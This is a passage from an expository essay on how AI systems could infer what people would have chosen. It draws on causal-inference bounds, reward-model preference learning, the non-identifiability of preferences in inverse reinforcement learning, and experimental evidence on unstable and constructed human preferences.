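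The surrogate's own way of thinking matters most when the patient's values conflict. In a rival proposal, Phillips and Wendler (2014) say that surrogates should choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued. The Mixed Judgment paper objects that this gives no guidance when the patient valued several things that now conflict, whereas a surrogate who has taken on those values can weigh them herself. That is true, but she would weigh them in her own way, so two daughters with exactly the same understanding of Phil could reach opposite decisions. The paper concedes that the result is at best "jointly autonomous", and an AI that used this method would be mixing Phil's values with its own way of weighing them.

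A referee asked whether Phil had come to value security above everything else by the end of his life. The paper answers that his anxious wishes probably don't qualify as values, because they seem to lack the depth and permanence of values, but that his daughter should follow them if they do. Whether she turns off the respirator therefore depends on whether his late fears count as part of what he valued or as an obstacle to it, which is very close to the earlier question of which Phil to ask.

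### What better prediction could settle

If we are unsure what a person would have chosen only because we lack information, a better predictor can remove the doubt. Someone who knows where the diamond is and what Fred wants can easily tell what he would have chosen, and more data about Ruth could turn a vague guess into a well-founded estimate of 60 per cent. But if 60 per cent is the real chance, no predictor can find out which drink she would have ordered. If Stefánsson's counterfacts exist, a predictor couldn't detect them either.

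A better predictor can't settle what the "if" should mean either, but it could work out the answer under each reasonable reading and show how much the choice of reading matters. When every reading gives the same answer, as with Fred and the diamond, the ambiguity doesn't matter. For Phil, though, a perfect simulation would show that he refuses the respirator at fifty and keeps it at seventy-five, and his daughter would still have to decide which answer to act on.

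## What can records of past choices show about choices never made?

To work out what someone would have chosen, an AI has to start from what people actually did. A hospital's records show the choice a patient made with the information she had that day, but even more careful record-keeping could not have captured the choice she would have made with other information.

Suppose Nora has severe arthritis in her knee and must decide whether to have the joint replaced. Her hospital can give her a detailed account of the risks, the recovery and the alternatives, or it can leave her with what she already knows. Statisticians write Y₀ for what she would choose without the extra information and Y₁ for what she would choose with it. These are her potential outcomes, the choices she would make under each condition. The hospital can see only one of them, Y₁ if it informs her and Y₀ if it doesn't. Holland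 (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He stressed that the impossibility lies in *observing* both outcomes. We can still have evidence about the missing one, but only with assumptions that we usually can't test.

Asking Nora twice, once before she gets the information and once after, may not show how it affects her choice. People run a similar test when they flick a switch to find out whether it works a lamp. Holland points out that this test assumes the lamp's response doesn't depend on when we try it and that the first trial doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions usually hold for lamps, but they may not hold for Nora, because once she has told her surgeon yes, she may stick to it for the sake of consistency. The hospital can't check for this by reversing the order, since she can't forget what she has read.

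The statistical solution is to study many patients instead. The hospital tosses a coin to decide whether each patient gets the information. The two groups are then alike on average, and the difference between their choices estimates the average effect of the information. Holland warns that this average may be irrelevant to any particular person, however carefully we estimate it.

### What a trial says about one patient

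Suppose that in a very large trial of this kind, 60 per cent of the uninformed patients choose surgery and 40 per cent of the informed ones do. It is tempting to conclude that the information changes the minds of 20 per cent of patients. But each patient belongs to one of four groups, and the trial doesn't show how large they are. Let *a* be the percentage who would choose surgery either way, *b* the percentage who would choose it only if uninformed, *c* the percentage who would choose it only if informed, and *d* the percentage who would never choose it. The trial tells us that

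a + b = 60

a + c = 40

a + b + c + d = 100

With three equations and four unknowns, one number stays free. If that number is *a*, then *b* = 60 − *a*, *c* = 40 − *a* and *d* = *a*. No group can be smaller than zero, so *a* can be anything from 0 to 40. The table gives three of the possibilities, all of which fit the trial perfectly.

| | a = 40 | a = 20 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
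| Surgery only if uninformed | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Surgery only if informed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Never surgery | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Choice depends on the information | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The share of patients whose choice depends on the information is *b* + *c*, or 100 − 2*a*, which can be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. Suppose Nora was in the uninformed group and chose surgery. She must be one of the *a* patients or one of the *b* patients, and only the *a* patients would still have chosen surgery with the information. The probability that she is one of the *a* patients is *a*/(*a* + *b*), or *a*/60, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

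At the far right of the table, the information reverses every single patient's choice. That is hard to believe, but the trial can't rule it out, and a larger trial would only measure the 60 and the 40 more precisely. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If P₀ and P₁ are the shares choosing surgery without and with the information, then for someone in Nora's position

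max(0, P₀ − P₁)/P₀ ≤ probability that she would have changed her mind ≤ min(P₀, 1 − P₁)/P₀

With 0.6 and 0.4, this gives a range of 1/3 to 1, so her probability of keeping to surgery is between 0 and 2/3, as before. Tian and Pearl proved that tightening these bounds requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends such formulas to cases with more than two options. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and stated assumptions fix it to a single value. This trial identifies the average effect of the information, but not its effect on Nora.

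The calculation also assumes that every patient has a definite choice under both conditions. Hájek would deny this for anyone whose choice was partly a matter of chance. Tian and Pearl use probabilities to represent our ignorance of fixed facts about people, and they acknowledge that their bounds depend on those facts staying the same.

### Narrowing the range

Knowing more about each patient narrows the range. Suppose half of the patients are over 70, and that 90 per cent of these choose surgery when uninformed and 70 per cent when informed. Among the younger patients the figures are 30 and 10 per cent, so the overall results are still 60 and 40. Only 10 per cent of the older patients decline surgery when uninformed and 30 per cent when informed, so at least 60 per cent would choose it either way. If Nora is over 70, the probability that she would still have chosen surgery if informed is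 now between 67 and 78 per cent. If she is younger, it is at most 33 per cent. An AI with detailed records could divide patients much more finely. If it could predict everybody's choice under each condition with certainty, the range would narrow to a single value.

We can narrow the range with a bolder assumption, that information sometimes turns people away from surgery but never towards it. Then *c* is zero, so *a* must be 40, *b* 20 and *d* 40. The choice depends on the information for exactly 20 per cent of patients, and Nora's probability of keeping to surgery is exactly 2/3. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. The trial would have refuted it if informed patients had chosen surgery more often than uninformed ones, but the trial can't confirm it, because every column of the table fits the results.

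An older review of studies with real patients, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, found that materials explaining the options reduced the number of people choosing major elective surgery by about a fifth across 15 studies. That is an average, and some people may have become more likely to choose it. In one study described in *Disparities across Diverse Populations in the Health and Treatment of Patients*, Black patients with knee arthritis who understood knee replacement better were more willing to have it. *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis* (Zhou, Patten and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial with 211 patients, found that a tool for predicting the results of surgery didn't significantly change their willingness to have it six months later. The tool may have changed hardly anyone's mind, or it may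 have put some people off and reassured about as many others.

A weaker assumption allows a few people to respond in the unexpected direction. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) shows how to calculate bounds under many such assumptions. If information persuades at most 5 per cent of patients to have surgery they would otherwise have refused, then *a* is between 35 and 40. The share whose choice depends on the information is between 20 and 30 per cent, and Nora's probability of still choosing surgery is between 58 and 67 per cent. These ranges are still useful, but the 5 per cent comes from the researcher's judgement. The method can show that an assumption contradicts the data, but not that the assumption is right.

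Sometimes a second kind of data makes such an assumption unnecessary. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit about Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomized trial, 1.6 per cent of people died with the drug and 1.4 per cent without it, so the drug looks mostly harmless. But in a survey of people who decided for themselves, half of whom took the drug, those who avoided it and died made up 1.4 per cent of everybody. The trial implies that the same share of everybody, 1.4 per cent, would die if nobody took the drug. The avoiders account for all of those deaths, so everyone who chose the drug, including Mr A, would have survived without it. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to give such a clear result. Still, a hospital could do something similar by combining its trial with records of patients who decided for themselves whether to read the information.

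Digital twins, detailed computer models that each stand in for one real person, can simulate both choices for each patient, but they can match all the observable data and still be wrong about how many people benefit. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment raises people's average score from 5 to 6. Two simulators reproduce the real spread of scores perfectly, both with the treatment and without it, and no observable data can tell them apart. In one, the people who score well with treatment are mostly those who would score well anyway, and 87 per cent of people benefit. In the other, they tend to be people who would otherwise do badly, and only 61 per cent benefit.

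Laudy points out that generating a person's two answers in separate runs of a language model treats them as independent. Suppose a model gives every patient in the surgery trial a 60 per cent chance of choosing surgery uninformed and a 40 per cent chance informed. Separate runs would then put 24 per cent of patients in the group that chooses surgery either way, and would imply that the information changes the choice of 52 per cent. The 52 per cent figure results from how the model was run, so it is not evidence about the patients.

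### When people choose their own conditions

Most of the records AI developers use don't come from randomized trials. To train a chatbot, developers often show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, which scores responses and tends to give the preferred one a higher score. They rely on these scores for responses that nobody has compared. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a problem about potential outcomes, in which each person has a preference for every pair of responses they might have seen, but developers observe it only for the pairs that person did see.

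Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three assumptions that together make the average unseen preferences identifiable:

- *Consistency.* The label a person gives is the preference they would have for that prompt and those responses.
- *Unconfoundedness.* Which texts people see is unrelated to what they would prefer.
- *Positivity.* Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of turning up.

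When people write their own prompts, they often break the assumption of unconfoundedness, because who they are affects both what they ask and which answers they prefer. Doctors ask about obscure medical topics and tend to like the detailed, jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model may learn from their choices that anyone asking about an obscure condition wants jargon, and then rate such answers highly when a frightened patient asks. The data don't show what the patient would have preferred, because patients rarely asked such questions. Randomly assigning prompts would help, as would recording who each person is and comparing similar people.

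Positivity can't hold for every possible text, because there are far more texts than anyone could read. Developers have to assume that a smaller set of features, such as length, tone and accuracy, explains what people prefer, and that the data include every combination of these features. If professional questions always get formal answers, the data can't show whether people want formality or merely put up with it. Even when all the assumptions hold, the comparisons identify only differences between rewards. Adding ten points to the reward for every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. This doesn't matter when an AI is choosing between two responses to the same prompt, but it means the scores can't show how much a person cares about one question compared with another.

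### From choices to preferences

An AI can sometimes predict what someone would choose without knowing what they want, but many AI proposals depend on knowing both. Suppose Ruth takes the tram to the park every Saturday. She may like the park, or she may just like riding the tram. Even if she is perfectly rational, her Saturday trips would be the same either way. If the tram company reroutes the line to the harbour, she will find another way to the park if that is what she loves, or ride to the harbour if she loves trams.

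This is a small case of a general result about inverse reinforcement learning. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, we can take any reward function r and build another one that predicts exactly the same behaviour:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the discount factor. Φ can assign any number to each situation. If Ruth gets a reward of 1 for being in the park, we can set Φ to −1 for the park and 0 everywhere else. This replaces the reward for being in the park with a reward of γ for taking the tram there. No amount of data of the same kind can distinguish the two rewards. But they lead to the same choices only while trams go where they went before, so Ruth's choices after a tram is rerouted can show which reward she has.

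Ruth may also be wrong about where the tram goes, in which case her behaviour reflects that mistaken belief as well as what she wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this problem for AI agents when an observer knows only part of their internal picture of the world, and considers which actions remain possible once conditions change. The honest prediction may then be a set of actions, just as the honest answer about Nora was a range of probabilities.

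### A chess player who loses

People make mistakes, and this causes a harder problem than the tram. Vera plays at a chess club and usually loses. Suppose an AI knows exactly what she would do in every position, against every opponent, tired or rested. This complete description of her behaviour is her policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what such an AI could conclude about what she wants. They split a policy into a reward function R, which represents her wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of her skill, biases and errors. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Several very different pairs fit Vera:

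- She wants to win and plans badly.
- She wants to lose and is bad at losing. Her failure to resign on the first move was a blunder, and the move that lost her queen was a rare success.
- She wants to make precisely the moves she makes, and does so perfectly.
- She wants nothing at all, and moves as she does out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into that policy. This is because a planner can produce Vera's moves whatever reward function it is given. We could therefore say that she wants rain in Peru and still correctly predict her moves in every game.

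All of these pairs give the same predictions of what Vera would do in any situation her policy covers. This includes games she will never play, and it can include what she would do after a coach had shown her a trap. The pairs give different predictions of what she would do if she reasoned without error, which we find by keeping her reward function and replacing her planner with a perfect one. If she wants to win, this idealized Vera plays superbly. If she wants to lose, she gives her pieces away as fast as the rules allow. If she wants to make her actual moves, nothing changes, and if she wants nothing, every move is equally good. An AI could therefore predict her choices perfectly across the first three degrees of change, from repeated questions to changed conditions, and still have no idea what the changed chooser would do. The policy also doesn't show whether the coach corrected Vera's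 reasoning or persuaded her to want something new.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and argue that this preference doesn't help here. A program that already contains Vera's policy needs only a few more lines to add "and she wants nothing" or "and she wants exactly this". The account on which she wants to lose is about as long as the sensible one, because it only reverses the signs of the reward function and the planner. The sensible account is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which moves are errors and how large each error is. They conjecture this last claim but don't prove it.

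The conjecture is open to doubt. Vera's moves may come from a wish to win and a limited ability to plan, and describing those two things may be the shortest way to generate her policy. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer, since a program would have to generate the policy first. The argument also seems to apply too widely. A law that simply lists everything that happens would "explain" the history of the universe, yet few people think that this stops physicists from preferring real laws. These are good objections to the claim about the empty explanations, but they don't help us reject the explanation that Vera wants to lose. Simplicity gives at most a negligible reason to think she wants to win rather than lose, and that difference matters most to an AI trying to help her.

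### Assumptions that pick out a preference

Nobody at the chess club wonders whether Vera wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they say don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few of them, combined with enough data, might be sufficient to infer what a person wants. Asking Vera what she wants is sensible too, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. To use it, an AI has to assume that people mostly mean what they say about themselves, even though Armstrong and Mindermann note that such answers can change with the order of the questions.

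The standard formula in assistance games, P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]), makes an assumption of this kind. Reversing the signs of both β and the utilities U leaves every probability the same. Designers rule out the reversed utilities by requiring β to be positive, so that people are more likely to choose what they value more. This assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data. The formula also treats errors as random, while many human errors are systematic. If Vera reliably makes the same mistake, a robot using this formula may infer that she prefers the result.

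Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes experiments in which a system learned how choices are made (the planner) along with what they aim for (the reward). Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planner had to be approximate, and the approximation reduced accuracy much more than the learning improved it. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human bias.

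A model of human error may not need to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under conditions its experiments were likely to satisfy, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, both in simulations and with demonstrations by real people. This is reassuring for designers whose model of how people reason is roughly right, but it doesn't help them check whether it is. It also doesn't cover large errors, such as a model in which Vera is trying to lose.

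If an AI knows about a person's biases, they can even help it infer her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference, but an overoptimistic person heads for the reward she values more. An observer who knows that she is overoptimistic can therefore infer her preference from the reward she heads for.

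Looking inside a person's brain might provide evidence that behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could see whether her decision procedure used the cards or Bob's manner, but we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. Even understanding the whole procedure may not be enough. The post *humans have no values* describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button. That description is complete, yet three different reward functions are still natural interpretations of what the agent wants.

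## How stable are people's choices?

The calculations about Nora treated her choice under each condition as fixed, and the argument about Vera assumed a complete description of how she plays. But many real people give a different answer when researchers ask them the same question again without changing anything, which is the smallest of the four degrees of change.

### The same question twice

Most experiments on the stability of choices use gambles, because researchers can repeat a gamble exactly and pay out real money on it. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave people the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. According to a table in Stott (2006), *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, the 80 participants reversed about a quarter of their choices after seven to ten days. Some people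 reversed none, and some reversed half, which is what we would expect if they had chosen by tossing a coin. In the seven other studies Stott lists, the average reversal rate ranges from 12 to 33 per cent.

People reverse their choices mostly when two options are about equally good to them. Stott reproduces a graph from a 1951 experiment in which people could repeatedly accept or refuse a bet that they had about a one-in-three chance of winning. Losing cost five cents. One participant always refused the bet when the prize was seven cents and always accepted it when the prize was 16 cents. Between those amounts, the participant accepted more often as the prize went up. Because of this pattern, an AI can often predict which choices a person will be inconsistent about.

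People choose inconsistently even when the questions come in the same order each time. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) gave 155 people the same gambles four times, sometimes in the same order and sometimes not. Two answers to the same question matched 80.7 per cent of the time, and the order made no difference. People became more consistent with practice, but they didn't get better at picking the gamble with the higher average payout, and they relied more on simple rules of thumb. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that someone has discovered what they really prefer. Practice doesn't make everyone more consistent, either. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey found that the noise in people's choices faded for some participants and stayed high for others.

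### The test-retest ceiling

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, which limits how accurately anyone can predict their choices. This limit is called the test-retest ceiling.

Suppose Ruth orders a cappuccino on 80 per cent of mornings and tea on the rest, and nothing we could observe distinguishes the tea mornings. The best possible program predicts a cappuccino every day and is right 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose we pick two mornings at random and check whether her orders match. The chance that they do is

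0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Her orders on Monday and Tuesday match only 68 per cent of the time, although a program can predict them with 80 per cent accuracy. Her general habit predicts Tuesday's order better than Monday's order does, because she may have ordered tea on Monday instead of her usual drink.

The match rate alone doesn't determine the ceiling. A customer might have firm habits on 36 per cent of occasions, which we can recognise in advance, and effectively toss a coin on the other 64 per cent. His orders would also match 68 per cent of the time, since half of the coin tosses agree by luck. But the best program can only guess on the coin-toss occasions, so its accuracy would be 68 per cent too. If repeated choices are independent and the odds stay the same, a match rate of 68 per cent is compatible with any ceiling from 68 to 80 per cent. For the participants in Orme and Hey's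 experiment, who repeated about 75 per cent of their choices, the ceiling would be between 75 and 85 per cent.

This matters when researchers divide a program's accuracy by how often people agree with themselves. The program that always predicts a cappuccino would score 80/68, or 118 per cent, just by repeating Ruth's usual order. A reader could wrongly take that score to mean that the program knows Ruth better than she knows herself.

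The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what the predictor can observe. If Ruth orders tea when she has slept badly, a program with access to her sleep tracker could be right more than 80 per cent of the time. This helps with counterfactuals about a particular Monday, as long as somebody recorded how she slept the night before.

### Months and years later

An AI might rely on records that are years old. The best evidence on how long preferences last concerns people's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of this willingness. Some measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, and others ask how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. Fewer are behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries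 or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each type of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for questions about willingness, 0.60 for questions about frequency and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, so about three quarters of the variation in scores on a typical task was noise. If the errors are random, no predictor's correlation with a score can exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Even an AI that knew each person's underlying attitude perfectly could reach a correlation of at most 0.78 for the questions about willingness and 0.5 for the tasks.

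Economists have often preferred tasks because people make real choices in them, sometimes for real money. But a task records how someone handled an unfamiliar problem once, and Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that skill with numbers may affect the result. When people describe their attitude to risk, they can draw on memories of many occasions. Reliability also varies with the subject. For questions about how often people do things, it was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical risks. Smoking is addictive, so the high figure may be weak evidence that people's preferences are stable.

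Different measures of risk preference also barely agree. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or lower. Random error doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the reliability of the measures explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well they agreed. A person can be consistently cautious with money but reckless on a motorbike. An AI that has learned how Ruth invests shouldn't assume it has learned a general "risk preference" that predicts whether she would accept a risky operation.

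Researchers know less about the long-term stability of other economic preferences, such as patience and generosity. In 2015, the economists Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter reported on villagers in Paraguay whom researchers had followed for almost ten years. The villagers' answers to survey questions about social preferences, such as trust, were quite stable, but their behaviour in experimental games that measured risk, time and social preferences was not. There is much the same contrast in the data on risk, although a study of one rural population isn't enough to establish how general it is.

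### Random error or deliberate mixing?

People may reverse their choices without meaning to. The obvious explanation is random error. A person may have a settled preference but sometimes fail to act on it, through inattention or because the options are hard to compare. The preference itself may also drift with mood and circumstances.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015 manuscript, published 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva argue that people often vary their choices on purpose. They asked people to choose between lotteries, repeating each question three times with other questions in between. As in earlier experiments, almost everyone (90 per cent) gave different answers to the same question at least once. They then asked questions three times in a row and told people about the repetition. Nobody could have forgotten their previous answer, yet 71 per cent still varied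 their choices. Most of those people later said they did so deliberately, usually to hedge.

Hedging makes some sense here because the experimenters paid each person for only one randomly chosen round. Someone torn between a safe lottery and a risky one could choose the safe one twice and the risky one once. If one of those three rounds determines the payment, they have a two-thirds chance of playing the safe lottery, a compromise that no single round offered. Some people even paid for such a compromise. When Agranov and Ortoleva offered to toss a coin between the lotteries for a small fee, 29 per cent accepted at least once.

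People also vary their answers to questions that don't involve lotteries. In short follow-up experiments, Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question three times in a row. When the question was about receiving money sooner or later, 34 per cent varied their answers, and when it was about dividing money between participants, 42 per cent did.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) accept that some people like to randomize when that option is obvious, but doubt that this explains ordinary inconsistency. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that people varied their answers almost only on "hard" questions, and that differences in the value of the lotteries explained little beyond that. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the lotteries in the hard questions were close in value, with average payouts that differed by at most $7.25, compared with at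 least $15 in the easy questions. People may have varied their answers because they made more errors when the options were close, as they do when judging which of two similar lines is longer.

To test whether people vary their choices because they want a mix of the options, researchers asked 103 people 37 questions four times each. Afterwards, participants could choose a mix of two lotteries directly by picking an urn of four balls, with zero to four balls for one lottery and the rest for the other. If someone had chosen the safe lottery three times out of four because they wanted that mix, they should now have picked the urn with three safe balls. The mixes people picked didn't match the proportions in their earlier choices. In a further experiment with 221 people, when a coin toss cost money, participants took it only 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of them never did.

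*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) argues that people sometimes vary their choices deliberately. In its experiment, 109 students chose between lotteries from a new set, answering each question several times. When the repetitions were spread out, answers varied on 34 per cent of the easy questions and 38 per cent of the hard ones. When the repetitions came in a row, this fell to 20 and 27 per cent. The paper treats the fall as a sign of how much inconsistency is accidental, and the remainder as mostly deliberate. But students answered each question four times when the repetitions were spread out and only three times when they came in a row, which gave them fewer chances to vary. Someone who picks the same lottery 90 per cent of the time, purely at random, will vary on 34 per cent of questions asked four times and 27 per cent of those asked three times. So the true fall may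 be smaller than the measured one. The remainder may also include ordinary errors, because people can feel torn again each time they see a question.

Random error is probably the main cause of inconsistent answers when people don't notice that a question is repeated. People also seem to vary their answers deliberately, but mostly when researchers make the repetition obvious, which may suggest to them that they should.

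The reason a person's choices vary matters when an AI acts on their behalf. Suppose Ruth chooses fund A over fund B in 70 per cent of cases. Whether she is making errors or mixing on purpose, the correct prediction for any one case is a 70 per cent chance of A. If her choices of B are errors, an AI that always picks A will serve her better than her own choices do. If she is deliberately spreading her money, the same AI will put all of it in one fund, which is what she has been trying to avoid.

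### Preferences formed while choosing

Both explanations so far assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. Many psychologists think people often work out what they prefer while answering, so the way someone asks the question helps determine the answer. They call this preference construction.

The classic evidence comes from preference reversals. Suppose one bet gives you a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while another gives you a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The bets are worth almost the same on average. When people choose between bets like these, they often pick the safer one. But when they say how little money they would accept to sell each bet, they often put a higher price on the riskier one. In an experiment published in 1971, 127 of 173 students asked for more money for the riskier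 bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The students only imagined owning the bets, but the reversals continued in later experiments with real money. Repeated trading in a market can make the usual reversal less common, though reversals in the opposite direction may then appear.

Random error alone doesn't explain these reversals well, because it gives no obvious reason for so many people to err in the same direction. Loomes and Pogrebna examined whether reversals disappear once we allow for chance in people's choices. They found that people were fairly regular both when choosing and when setting prices, but seemed to think about the two tasks very differently. An AI could therefore learn to predict both Ruth's choices and her prices accurately and still have no answer to which bet she prefers.

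In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave the highest price they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products based on their answers. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The numbers also influenced what students would pay for a cordless trackball, but more than 95 per cent of them valued the keyboard more.

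The students might not have known what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues also tested something with no market price. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents. Hearing the sound repeatedly didn't remove the difference. People also wanted more money for longer sounds, so one person's answers would have looked sensible if seen alone.

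In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same team asked whether people even know if an experience is good or bad. They offered students a poetry reading by one of their professors. They first asked some students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and others whether they would attend if paid $2. When the students learned that the reading was free, 35 per cent of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of the second.

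Later researchers found weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that irrelevant numbers had very little influence on how people valued ordinary goods and lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the unpleasant-sound experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The keyboard result came from a single class of 55 students, so its threefold difference in price is a poor guide to how easily people's valuations move. A first number may still have some influence when people have little idea what something is worth to them.

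People can fail to notice that they haven't received what they chose, a phenomenon called choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the switch immediately in only 13 per cent of those trials. Even counting everyone who later said they had suspected something, no more than 26 per cent of the switches were detected. Some people explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

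Hall, Johansson and colleagues later did something similar with moral and political opinions. In a 2012 study, 160 people rated how far they agreed with moral statements, and the experimenters then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of people accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers. In a 2013 study, the experimenters altered Swedish voters' answers about political issues before an election, and the voters noticed at most 22 per cent of the changes.

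These results don't show that people had no preference. Someone may forget which of two similar faces they picked, or trust a form that appears to be in their own handwriting. The team's experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket suggests that the difference between the options matters. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, but up to half when the flavours were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. Other researchers have also found choice blindness, although the proportion of people who notice varies widely between tasks. The experiments are stronger evidence against relying on people's explanations. If people can give sincere reasons for a choice they never made, an AI can't assume that the reasons they give for their real choices produced those choices.

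### What stays the same

Much of this evidence comes from choices that people had little reason to care about or had never faced before, and some preferences and values seem more stable. Bagaïni and colleagues found that people's own descriptions of their willingness to take risks were nearly as stable as major personality traits. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI developers should stop treating preferences as fixed, but they distinguish passing wants from goals, identities and broad values, which tend to last longer. Most patients also keep the same wishes about end-of-life treatment, though a sizeable minority change them.

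Political opinions can look unstable largely because surveys measure them badly. In 2008, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed that people's positions on policy become much more stable when researchers average their answers to many questions about the same issue. Averaging works because random errors tend to cancel out. If *r* is the correlation between a person's single answers and *k* is the number of answers we average, the correlation between two such averages is

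k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of ten answers correlate at 0.87 when single answers correlate at only 0.4. The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same thing and that the errors are independent. If so, someone whose individual answers look erratic may have a very stable opinion.

This helps an AI that needs to know roughly what a person cares about, but it helps less with predicting a single decision. A voter who reliably favours spending more on health may still be undecided about a particular hospital. Averaging also doesn't remove the influence of wording if all the questions push people in the same direction. If every question about a treatment mentions the chance of dying and none mentions the chance of surviving, the average will be stable but will still reflect the emphasis on dying.

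If people are inconsistent because of random error, there can still be a definite probability that a person would have chosen a given option, and an AI can try to learn it. Hájek allows this kind of graded claim. There can also be a definite probability when people deliberately mix their choices, provided we specify whether they expect to choose once or several times. When people construct their preferences, the probability may depend on how they are asked. For example, "She would have sold the bet for $5" may be true if she had been asked for a price straight away, but false if she had first been asked whether she would take $1.

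An AI could still predict Ruth's answer under each wording, much as it could for each reading of what Phil would have decided. But if she accepts an operation when she hears that 90 per cent of patients survive and refuses it when she hears that 10 per cent die, more data about her won't show which answer is the real one. An assistant that asks her directly has to describe the operation one way or another, and its wording may determine her answer.

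## How well do people predict their own choices and those of people close to them?

Ruth's assistant could try several ways of describing the operation until it found one she accepted as fair. Her answer would still be a prediction about herself, and people often predict their own choices badly. Researchers can check this by asking some people what they would do in a situation, then putting other people in it to see what they do.

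### Imagined and real reactions

In 2001, the psychologists Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. The researchers then invited 50 other women to what seemed to be a real interview for a research job, where the interviewer asked half of them the same questions. All 25 answered every question, though about a third politely asked why he wanted to know. Of the women who imagined the interview, 2 per cent expected to feel afraid, but 40 per cent of those who were asked the questions in person did.

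An AI that relied on the first group's answers would have been wrong about how most of the second group behaved. It might still have been right about their preferences, because women who answered the questions may have badly wanted to refuse.
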